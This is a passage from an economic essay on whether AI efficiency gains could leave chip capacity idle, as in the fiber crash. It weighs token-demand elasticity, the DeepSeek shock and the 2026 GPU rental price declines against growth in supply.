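
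For useful output per operation, the table uses the 3.22 from the science test and the ends of its confidence interval.

| Case, after one year | Chips | Speed per chip | Useful output per operation | AI supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips only | 1.84 | 1.36 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Better software and models only | 1 | 1 | 3.22 | 3.2 |
| Both, central estimate | 1.84 | 1.36 | 3.22 | 8.1 |
| Both, low estimate | 1.84 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
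| Both, high estimate | 1.84 | 1.36 | 6.75 | 16.9 |

The second row is the equivalent of DWDM, since it assumes that nobody buys new chips. Capacity per fiber in the largest commercial systems grew about 2.1-fold a year between 1996 and 2000, which is slower than the central estimate for AI. If the AI rate held for four years, output per installed chip would rise about 107-fold, slightly more than the hundredfold that Odlyzko gives for fiber. At the low end of the interval, the gain would be less than sixfold.

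The hardware is also growing faster than the fiber networks did. Fiber miles grew fivefold in four years, while growth of 2.5-fold a year compounds to 39-fold over the same period. Divergent Compute makes the general point in *Jevons or DWDM?* that efficiency gains add to the capacity of a fleet that is still growing.

However, the 3.22 figure refers to the price of matching an old score. It applies to the whole supply only if customers are content with last year's results. A customer who always wants the best available model may save little.

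### Slowing chips or wasteful models?

Alderson argues in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that the comparison with fiber fails because hardware improvement has slowed. Chips' performance per watt improves by about 40 percent a year, more slowly than before 2020, and new chips draw much more power. Next year's chip will be only somewhat better, so today's should keep its value.

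Later evidence is less favorable to this view. Epoch AI's figures show performance per dollar improving faster after the middle of 2024, and in vLLM's test a new chip produced 7.8 times as much as one from two years earlier. A more basic problem is that Alderson mainly compares DWDM with new chips, but new software on old chips is a closer match. Alderson does name an efficiency breakthrough as the biggest risk to the current building boom, but saw no sign of one.

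OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, by contrast, suggests that several inefficiencies together inflate the need for computing about a millionfold. It reasons that if a new model needs a tenth of the computing to match an old one, then 90 percent of the old model's computing was waste. A model like GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, which OpenMined compares to a librarian who reads every book in the library before giving each word of an answer. The paper also counts as inefficiencies the extra parameters that models need during training and the practice of training each new model from scratch.

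Little evidence supports that number. Most of it comes from estimating how many books a library section contains and assuming that a model could be equally selective. OpenMined admits that its estimates are crude. It credits DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design with a 25- to 50-fold saving, which is roughly the number of sections in its imagined library. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on other studies, put the gain in training at about twofold. The figures measure different things, but they show why counting unused parameters is a poor way to estimate savings. A model that uses only a few parameters at a time may need many more in total.

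Calling the difference waste also requires hindsight. By the same reasoning, a fiber with one 2.5-gigabit channel wasted more than 99 percent of its capacity in 1990, when nobody could buy the equipment to use the rest. OpenMined's argument about timing is stronger. A DWDM upgrade needed lasers, amplifiers and a crew to install them, while every competitor can use a better AI method almost as soon as a developer publishes it.

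The hardware limits how much serving software can achieve. TileRT, a serving program that SemiAnalysis tested in August 2026, combines the thousands of small steps in writing a token into one continuous program, so the chip no longer pauses between them. Running GLM-5 with eight-bit numbers on eight B200 chips, it gave a single user 494 tokens per second, compared with 136 for the best conventional program at the same precision. TileRT thus reached about a third of the memory limit of roughly 1,500 tokens per second, although speculative decoding can push output above that limit. By comparison, Ciena's 16-channel system of 1996 used less than a thousandth of what the fiber could theoretically carry.

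In exchange for its speed, TileRT serves only one request at a time, supports very few models, and needs substantial engineering work for each new design. SemiAnalysis also points out that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

Better models face no such fixed limit, because they change how much work the chip has to do. No one has a formula like Shannon's for the minimum computing a good answer requires, so planners can neither rule out OpenMined's millionfold saving nor rely on it.

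### Chips draw power and age

A carrier pays almost nothing to leave a fiber dark, and the glass lasts for decades, whereas a chip needs electricity and cooling, and its owner usually replaces it within years as better ones arrive. According to Alderson, NVIDIA's leading chip drew 300 watts in 2017, 700 in 2022 and up to 1,200 in 2024. A building with enough power for 1,000 of the 2022 chips can therefore run only about 580 of the 2024 ones at full power, and may first need liquid cooling.

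New chips take longer to add than new wavelengths because of the power they need. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, which is as long as a new fiber route could take. Improving the serving software avoids this delay, as with NVIDIA's 2.77-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1, which used the same chips and the same amount of power.

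AI developers also tend to spend their savings on better models. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent improvement in benchmark scores required more expensive models. Reasoning models, for instance, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improves results as much as a tenfold increase in training computing would, but it makes each answer much more expensive. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading models grows fivefold a year while the cost grows 3.5-fold, so developers are using cheaper computing to train larger models and also spending more money.

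Some users use the efficiency gains to get faster answers. Anthropic's "fast mode" gives answers about 2.5 times as quickly for 6 to 12 times the price, and Patel and colleagues explain that this needs only smaller batches, not special hardware. The chips produce fewer tokens in total, but each token brings in more revenue. Carriers had no equivalent way to use spare capacity, because a bit was worth the same to the customer whether it traveled over an 80-channel fiber or had the fiber to itself.

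Coherent equipment made old dark fiber more useful, but a chip that sits idle for even two years has to compete with new ones that do more work per watt. If the building is short of power, its owner may do better to unplug the old chip.

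## Would such gains leave AI computing capacity idle?

Efficiency gains leave chips idle if customers don't want the extra output, even at a lower price. Suppose better software multiplies what a fleet of chips can produce by g, and competition divides the price by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is e, customers buy gᵉ times as much, and the share of capacity in use changes by:

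**change in use = gᵉ ÷ g = gᵉ⁻¹**

After a tenfold gain, customers buy about 20 times as many tokens if elasticity is 1.3, so use of computing capacity doubles. If elasticity is 0.7, they buy only five times as many, and use halves. Revenue changes by the same factor as use, because customers buy gᵉ times as many tokens at 1/g of the old price.

People in the AI industry usually discuss this as the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, argued that using coal more efficiently would increase total coal consumption. Computing hardware is AI's equivalent of coal, and efficiency gains increase the need for it only if the elasticity of demand is above one. The number of tokens grows at any elasticity above zero, so even a rapid rise in token counts doesn't by itself show that the paradox is occurring.

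Demand also grows for reasons other than price, such as better models and new uses, and owners keep adding chips. If the other causes multiply demand by D and new hardware multiplies the fleet's computing power by H, then:

**change in use = (D ÷ H) × gᵉ⁻¹**

The last column of the table uses the annual rates estimated earlier, 2.5-fold for installed computing power and 3.22-fold for output per operation. It assumes the rent for a unit of computing power stays the same.

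| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold efficiency gain alone | Growth in demand from other causes needed each year to keep the fleet equally busy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Halves | 3.6-fold |
| 1 | Stays the same | 2.5-fold |
| 1.3 | Doubles | 1.8-fold |

Even at an elasticity of 1.3, efficiency gains alone don't keep a fleet busy when it is growing this fast. Cheaper chips make this easier. If their owners pass on the 49 percent annual improvement in performance per dollar, the middle figure falls from 2.5-fold to about 1.7-fold.

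Use can't double if the chips are already more than half busy. Customers then compete for the available capacity, and rents rise or token prices fall by less than g. Sellers may also keep part of the gain. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38 to about 70 percent in a year. By that estimate, the cost of serving each dollar of revenue fell from about 62 cents to about 30, and customers didn't receive all of the savings as lower prices.

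### How much more do customers buy when prices fall?

The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from competing companies. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily changes in those prices to estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one.

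The figure is probably lower for the market as a whole. When one host cuts its price, it takes some business from other hosts of the same model, which it would not gain if they all cut prices together. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the market. Two of the four work for Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, companies that would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data, estimating an average elasticity of about 0.78 and finding that customers who switch models mostly stay within the open or proprietary group.

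OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes something close to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, developers could use two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at a discount, which for most of that time was 60 percent on Terra and 90 percent on Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. A third model, Sol, had launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, and its use rose only 1.1-fold, so novelty doesn't explain the jump.

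Spending on Luna rose by about 38 percent (13.8 × 0.1 = 1.38), which implies an elasticity of about 1.1. Spending on Terra more than doubled, for an elasticity of about 1.9. But OpenRouter calculates that roughly three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. This could have happened without customers switching, because a growing model takes share from its rivals even if nobody leaves them, and most rivals' token counts rose during the discount. The experiment shows that developers respond strongly to the price of one model, but it doesn't measure the market-wide elasticity.

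OpenRouter also reports that nearly a third of the customers who tried the discounted models kept using them after the promotion ended. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, because OpenAI had cut Luna's list price by 80 percent during the promotion, so Luna was still far cheaper afterwards than it had been before.

All of these measurements cover days or weeks. Over a longer period, developers can build products that make sense only at the lower price. Deerfield Green's *The Jevons paradox of AI* cites a January 2026 paper by Zhang and Zhang, who argue that cheap tokens lead developers to redesign their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) to use much more computing. The long-run elasticity could therefore be well above one, but nobody has measured it.

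### Four views of a surplus

SemiAnalysis has argued that improvements in serving software won't create a surplus of computing capacity. Divergent Compute quotes it as writing, "We think cheaper tokens don't shrink demand, they grow it." As worded, this is true at any price elasticity of demand above zero, so it doesn't settle whether the chips stay in use.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made a stronger argument in a podcast interview, which 龙 summarizes in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. Patel argues that each new model can do so many more useful tasks than the last that demand will always grow faster than computing power. In this argument, demand grows because models improve, and price hardly matters. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) wrote in *AI Value Capture* in May that agents had sharply raised the value of a token while better hardware and software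 cut the cost of producing it. No one can yet check Patel's prediction that demand will always grow faster, and SemiAnalysis is close to the companies selling the computing power. Its benchmark runs on more than $50 million of hardware donated by cloud and AI companies.

Divergent Compute accepts that tokens will get cheaper and that people will use more of them, but argues that revenue may not keep up with the about $540 billion companies have committed to pay for computing. Internet traffic also kept growing throughout the telecom crash.

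The distinction is right, but the essay's test is too strict. It requires revenue to grow more than tenfold when the price falls tenfold, which means customers must buy more than a hundred times as much, an elasticity above 2. Revenue rises as soon as they buy more than ten times as much. Divergent Compute also says that revenue must grow faster than capacity per dollar, but it only needs to grow faster than the cost of the fleet. If a dollar buys five times as much capacity as before and companies spend twice as many dollars, a threefold rise in revenue still leaves them better off.

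Alderson expects demand from agents to outrun supply. In 2025, Alderson cited Anthropic figures showing that a simple agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents about 15 times as many. A single session with a coding agent can use more than 150,000 tokens. In Alderson's account, companies can't tell whether three years of growth will require 3 to 4 times the present infrastructure or 30 to 50 times. Most will build for the larger number because losing customers to a rival is worse than owning too many chips.

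Alderson thinks such a surplus would be temporary, and it would be brief if companies overestimated growth only slightly. If they build for 50-fold growth in demand over three years and get 30-fold, demand catches up in less than six months at the same pace. But if demand grows only fourfold, which is within Alderson's own range, catching up takes another five and a half years, and by then many of the chips would no longer be worth running.

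Nandlall (2026) thinks in *What will an AI crash look like?* that the AI boom could end like the fiber boom, with large losses for investors. Utilities and infrastructure funds might then buy the assets cheaply and use them for the next phase of growth.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, investors had to decide quickly between these views. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on chip time for the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than planned, and on January 27 NVIDIA lost about 17 percent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion.

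Deerfield Green quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoking the Jevons paradox: "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket." Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers, so it stood to benefit if he was right.

Use did skyrocket, though much of it was outside DeepSeek's own service. About four months after R1's release, SemiAnalysis found that use of R1 and the related model V3 on other companies' servers had grown nearly 20-fold, while DeepSeek's own share of users was falling. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investor in AI companies, that businesses' spending on direct access to models also more than doubled in the first half of 2025, reaching $8.4 billion.

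Chip buyers did not cut back either. By Alderson's count, Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested $212 billion in 2024 and planned to invest at least $255 billion in 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites JPMorgan figures reported by The Information that put shipments of new AI chips at 10.1 million in 2025, an estimated 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

The episode is strong evidence against the idea that a surprise efficiency gain quickly leaves chips idle. However, it is a poor measure of elasticity because R1 not only lowered prices but, as a reasoning model, also increased the number of tokens per answer.

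Many customers also did not switch to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90 percent less than proprietary ones of similar quality, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30 percent. Models at the level of 2023's best became about 1,000 times cheaper, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved on to better models.

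### More tokens, and how much more money?

OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025 up to early December. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its later volume at about 250 trillion a month, while its revenue per token had fallen by about 60 percent. Some of that growth came from developers who switched to OpenRouter, and some from cheap Chinese models on which OpenRouter earns very little. *Jevons or Bust*, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, looked at similar data. The price per token had fallen to about a third of its earlier level and paid use had risen. The firm would like the lower price to have caused the increase, but admitted that it was hard to tell whether it had.

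Until the summer, revenue clearly kept pace with computing power. Wing VC, another investor, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to an annual rate of more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $65 billion in 19 months. Their combined revenue grew about 22-fold in one and a half to two years. Installed computing power, growing 2.5-fold a year, would have increased four- to sixfold in that time. An annual rate extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company earned over the past year, but no plausible correction closes a gap of that size.

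These sales grew while the best models were becoming more expensive. According to Tunguz, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's flagship had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Customers were paying for new abilities. In the formula, most of the growth probably came from D, because price cuts can't explain rising sales of models that cost more.

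*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by the autumn, token prices had plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Use surged, but spending growth slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most, because "you can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done."

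Budgets help explain this. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. A customer who always spends up to such a limit has an elasticity of exactly one, so when the price halves, it buys twice as many tokens for the same money. Such customers absorb every efficiency gain, but their spending doesn't rise to pay for more chips. If all customers behaved this way while the fleet grew 2.5-fold, only 40 percent of it would be busy after a year, unless rents fell.

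Divergent Compute named slowing revenue growth and faster gains in capacity per dollar as the signs of another fiber crash. Epoch AI's figures show that performance per dollar has been improving faster since mid-2024, and Phillips now reports that spending is growing more slowly. Both conditions may therefore have been met, though a few months of data from one payments company is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. AI companies' revenue could also still be rising quickly, even if its growth has slowed.

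### Chip rents before and after November

Chip rental prices measure scarcity more directly than token counts do. According to Divergent Compute, at the beginning of 2024 renting NVIDIA's H100, then the leading chip, cost more than $7 an hour, and by 2026 the typical price was about $3. A fall of that size is normal for a chip once better ones have overtaken it.

Rents for AI chips rose in 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes an index of completed H100 rentals that had risen 4.6 percent in the 30 days to mid-October, although the H100 was by then two generations behind. The rent for the newer B200 rose much faster. Parekh reports that by late November it was still 48 percent higher than in late August, while the price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen by 49 percent.

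Parekh reads this as short-term support for the Jevons paradox, because demand for chips rose as tokens got cheaper. To keep the same margin, a company that rents chips to sell tokens and faces both changes would have to get about 2.9 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time (1.48 ÷ 0.51). That is nearly a year's worth of efficiency gains in three months. The largest AI companies were probably affected less, since they rent most of their chips on long contracts at prices fixed earlier.

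Then some rents fell, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (November 30) described "a sudden overhang of supply." 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays the main figure, a drop of 30 to 40 percent within weeks in rents on multi-year leases for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centers, had cut its price for small clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about 23 percent below the market rate.

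Other measures showed a smaller decline. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports price increases for three of four chips in the last full week of the month.

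| What was measured | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts, some advanced chips (The Information) | A few weeks to late November | −30 to −40% |
| SpaceX's price for small clusters (Parekh) | November | −20 to −35% |
| B300, index of actual deals (Parekh) | From mid-October | −24% |
| B300 and GB300 contracts (华尔街见闻) | November | −10% |
| B200, index of actual deals (Parekh) | From early November | −9% |
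| B300, implied price (EconoTimes) | Week to November 28 | −5.7% |
| H100, implied price (EconoTimes) | Week to November 28 | +2.1% |
| B200, implied price (EconoTimes) | Week to November 28 | +4.7% |
| H200, implied price (EconoTimes) | Week to November 28 | +14.7% |

These figures can all be right, because they cover different contracts, chips and weeks. The weekly increases deserve the least weight, because a jump of nearly 15 percent in a week, for a chip whose biggest renter has just given notice, suggests a market with few deals. The B300's price fell on every measure. It is the newest chip in the table, so new deliveries should have affected its price first.

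Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that there are now two markets. He said rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need a fast network, and still rising sharply for the large, well-connected clusters used to train models. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a month from renting out such clusters, so Musk has a financial interest in this view. But SpaceX was also trying to rent chips from others to run its own Grok models, which would be odd if there were a general glut.

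### What caused the fall?

SemiAnalysis attributes the November decline to new supply, and denies that demand has weakened. For most of 2026, AI laboratories and large cloud companies took nearly all new chips on contracts of about five years. Little remained for anyone wanting a lease of under three years, so those prices came from a small number of deals and were badly distorted. As 华尔街见闻 reports, three sources then added supply to this part of the market:

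- An NVIDIA program is bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online with partner companies, mostly for leases of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and plans to put it on the short-term market in the belief that customers will come.
- About 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting needs new tenants because of an American export rule.

The rule stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it accounts for less than 8 percent of the 3.9 gigawatts, but it probably had a larger share of the effect on November's prices, because the chips it covers already exist and much of SpaceX's capacity does not. Future deliveries can also lower prices before they arrive. Buyers could already reserve up to 20,000 GB300 chips from February 2027, and a customer with that option has little reason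 to sign an expensive lease in November.

财联社 reports that The Information also cites the export rule and adds two demand-side causes, higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers. A company can still want AI servers but have no use for them until its data center is ready, so servers can go unsold while working capacity is scarce. This would explain why servers went unsold even as Musk offered to rent GB300s, since his offer was open only to suppliers whose chips were already installed and running.

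None of these accounts names efficiency as a cause, and the timing makes it an unlikely one. Software improves over months, so a 30 percent drop in a few weeks looks much more like the result of a regulation, a large landlord's decision and a delivery schedule. Rents for the B200 also rose by half while token prices fell by half.

Efficiency may still have contributed by limiting how much new capacity customers needed. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some startups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for other tenants. The brokers' accounts don't show whether this was because customers never came, because the startups had switched to cheaper models, or because their engineers had got more out of each chip. The slower spending that Ramp observed also suggests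 that efficiency contributed, since Kharazian attributes it to cheaper models.

### What could keep computing scarce?

Construction is the slowest step. Alderson says a data center takes two to three years, while an order of chips takes 6 to 12 months, so a company that wants more capacity in 2027 and has no building under way is mostly too late. Phillips expects higher borrowing costs and growing political opposition to make construction more expensive. But buildings begun during the boom have yet to open. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a report on 2027 whose title includes the phrase "+50GW in a Single Year", which is about 13 times the new supply that unsettled the rental market in November. Construction delays therefore explain scarcity more convincingly in 2026 than in 2027.

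Electricity limits how many of those buildings can run at full power. According to 龙, Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic alone to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. But scarce power limits only H in the formula, not g, so it makes better software more valuable.

A shortage of memory chips would work in much the same way. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it. JPMorgan's forecast of 43 percent more AI chips in 2027 can come true only if memory production grows enough to equip them. Software that needs less memory per user would let the same supply serve more users, as four-bit numbers do.

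Epoch AI considers a shortage of computing likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that must keep long documents in memory, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. Demand is hard to estimate partly because greater efficiency lowers the computing needed for each token but also raises demand by making new uses affordable.

If supply does overtake demand, the chips will probably get cheap to rent before they go idle. A carrier had to spend another dollar or two to light each dollar's worth of dark fiber, but an installed chip needs little more than electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 drawing 700 watts uses 7 cents of electricity an hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server triple that, 21 cents is only 7 percent of the late-November rent of $2.95 an hour. An owner who has no better use for the power will therefore accept a very low rent before switching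 the chip off.

Such chips have customers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a company running open models on rented hardware can produce a million tokens for 12 to 35 cents if it keeps the chips fully busy, and argues that demand from such companies gives older chips a longer useful life. Few companies keep their hardware fully busy, and Ornn sells price data to people who trade and finance chips. But lower rents would strengthen the argument, and the buyers Nandlall expects after a crash could charge those lower rents because they would have paid much less for the chips than the first owners did.

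Falling rents also slow new supply. 财联社 notes that they reduce cloud companies' profits, and the companies may then order fewer chips. With lead times of 6 to 12 months, buyers can cut those orders well before a half-finished data center opens, and leave the building empty until a later generation of chips is available. SpaceX's tenants can exit their contracts sooner, because either side can end them with 90 days' notice.
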